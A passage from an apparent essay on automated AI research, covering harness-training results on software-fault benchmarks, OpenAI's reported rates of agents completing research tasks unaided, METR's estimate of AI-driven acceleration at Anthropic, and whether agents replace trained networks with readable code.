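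On three sets of real software faults, the model trained with HarnessAdapt-RL fixed an average of 44.9% on its first attempt. The same model fixed 35.3% after ordinary training with a minimal harness, and 39.0% after training with OpenHands, a harness designed by people. The comparison with OpenHands isn't quite fair, because that run did not include the written advice, which raised the score by 3.0 points with the minimal harness. If the advice had helped OpenHands equally, HarnessAdapt-RL's lead over it would have been about three points instead of six.

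The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that human reviewers rejected 34% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, one of the three test sets. Broken tasks affect every version of the model, so they probably don't explain the ranking, but they make small score differences between versions less reliable.

The finished agent is part network and part code. When Tang and colleagues removed the new tools without changing the trained weights, the agent's score fell by up to 7.7 points. A person can read the code for the tools, including the one that runs the tests, but can't read the policy that learned to use them.

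### What OpenAI's agents do all day

These projects each gave an agent one well-prepared problem. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers everyday research. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

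Success depended heavily on the type of work. The figures for technical questions and for building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same report.

| Type of work | Completed unaided |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
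| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures for broader categories, including 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. A project usually needs several kinds of work. If one required infrastructure, a launch, monitoring and analysis, and agents succeeded at each independently at the reported rates, they would finish all of it unaided about 7% of the time. The low figure for building environments also matters because AutoTTS left that job to people.

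Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) notes that the rise since March may partly reflect a change in what researchers hand over. It also describes who had the main ideas for OpenAI's recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety still credited people with every main idea.

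Most of this work seems to go into training better networks. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much of AI research as an effort to improve the company's core models, and lists the steps from designing an improvement to including it in a large training run. In the same month Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "AI is grown, more than designed", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

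No one has directly measured how much agent labour goes into replacing networks with explicit programs. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Under this scheme, code for a training run would count as building whether or not the aim was to make a network unnecessary. Scattered examples exist on both sides. Google chose AlphaEvolve's readable scheduling rule over a trained network, but it also used AlphaEvolve to speed up part of Gemini's training, cutting total training time by about 1%.

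### Whether the gap has changed

Automation has probably widened the gap between the most capable AI systems and designed ones. Infobae also reports a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks reviewing work inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Nobody has reported a comparable acceleration for designed systems that do the same range of work. The coding agents that write decision programs also improve when their underlying models do, but so far their successes have been on much narrower tasks.

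The acceleration is an estimate for one company, and it doesn't show that an hour of agent labour helps search more than it helps design from first principles. Laboratories may have assigned far more agents to search. A company whose product is based on trained networks has an obvious reason to improve them and little reason to pay for an uncertain attempt to replace them.

Automation has blurred the distinction between design and search in training methods. Lion is a short formula that evolutionary search found and people simplified. People derived Muon but used machines to tune its constants, and AutoTTS's program came from an agent that diagnosed failures but kept whatever scored best. The distinction is as clear as it was in 2020 for the trained model, because a person who understands every line of Lion still can't say what the network it trained has learned. OpenAI could make the next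 few years easier to judge by reporting how many times its agents replaced a trained component with readable code.
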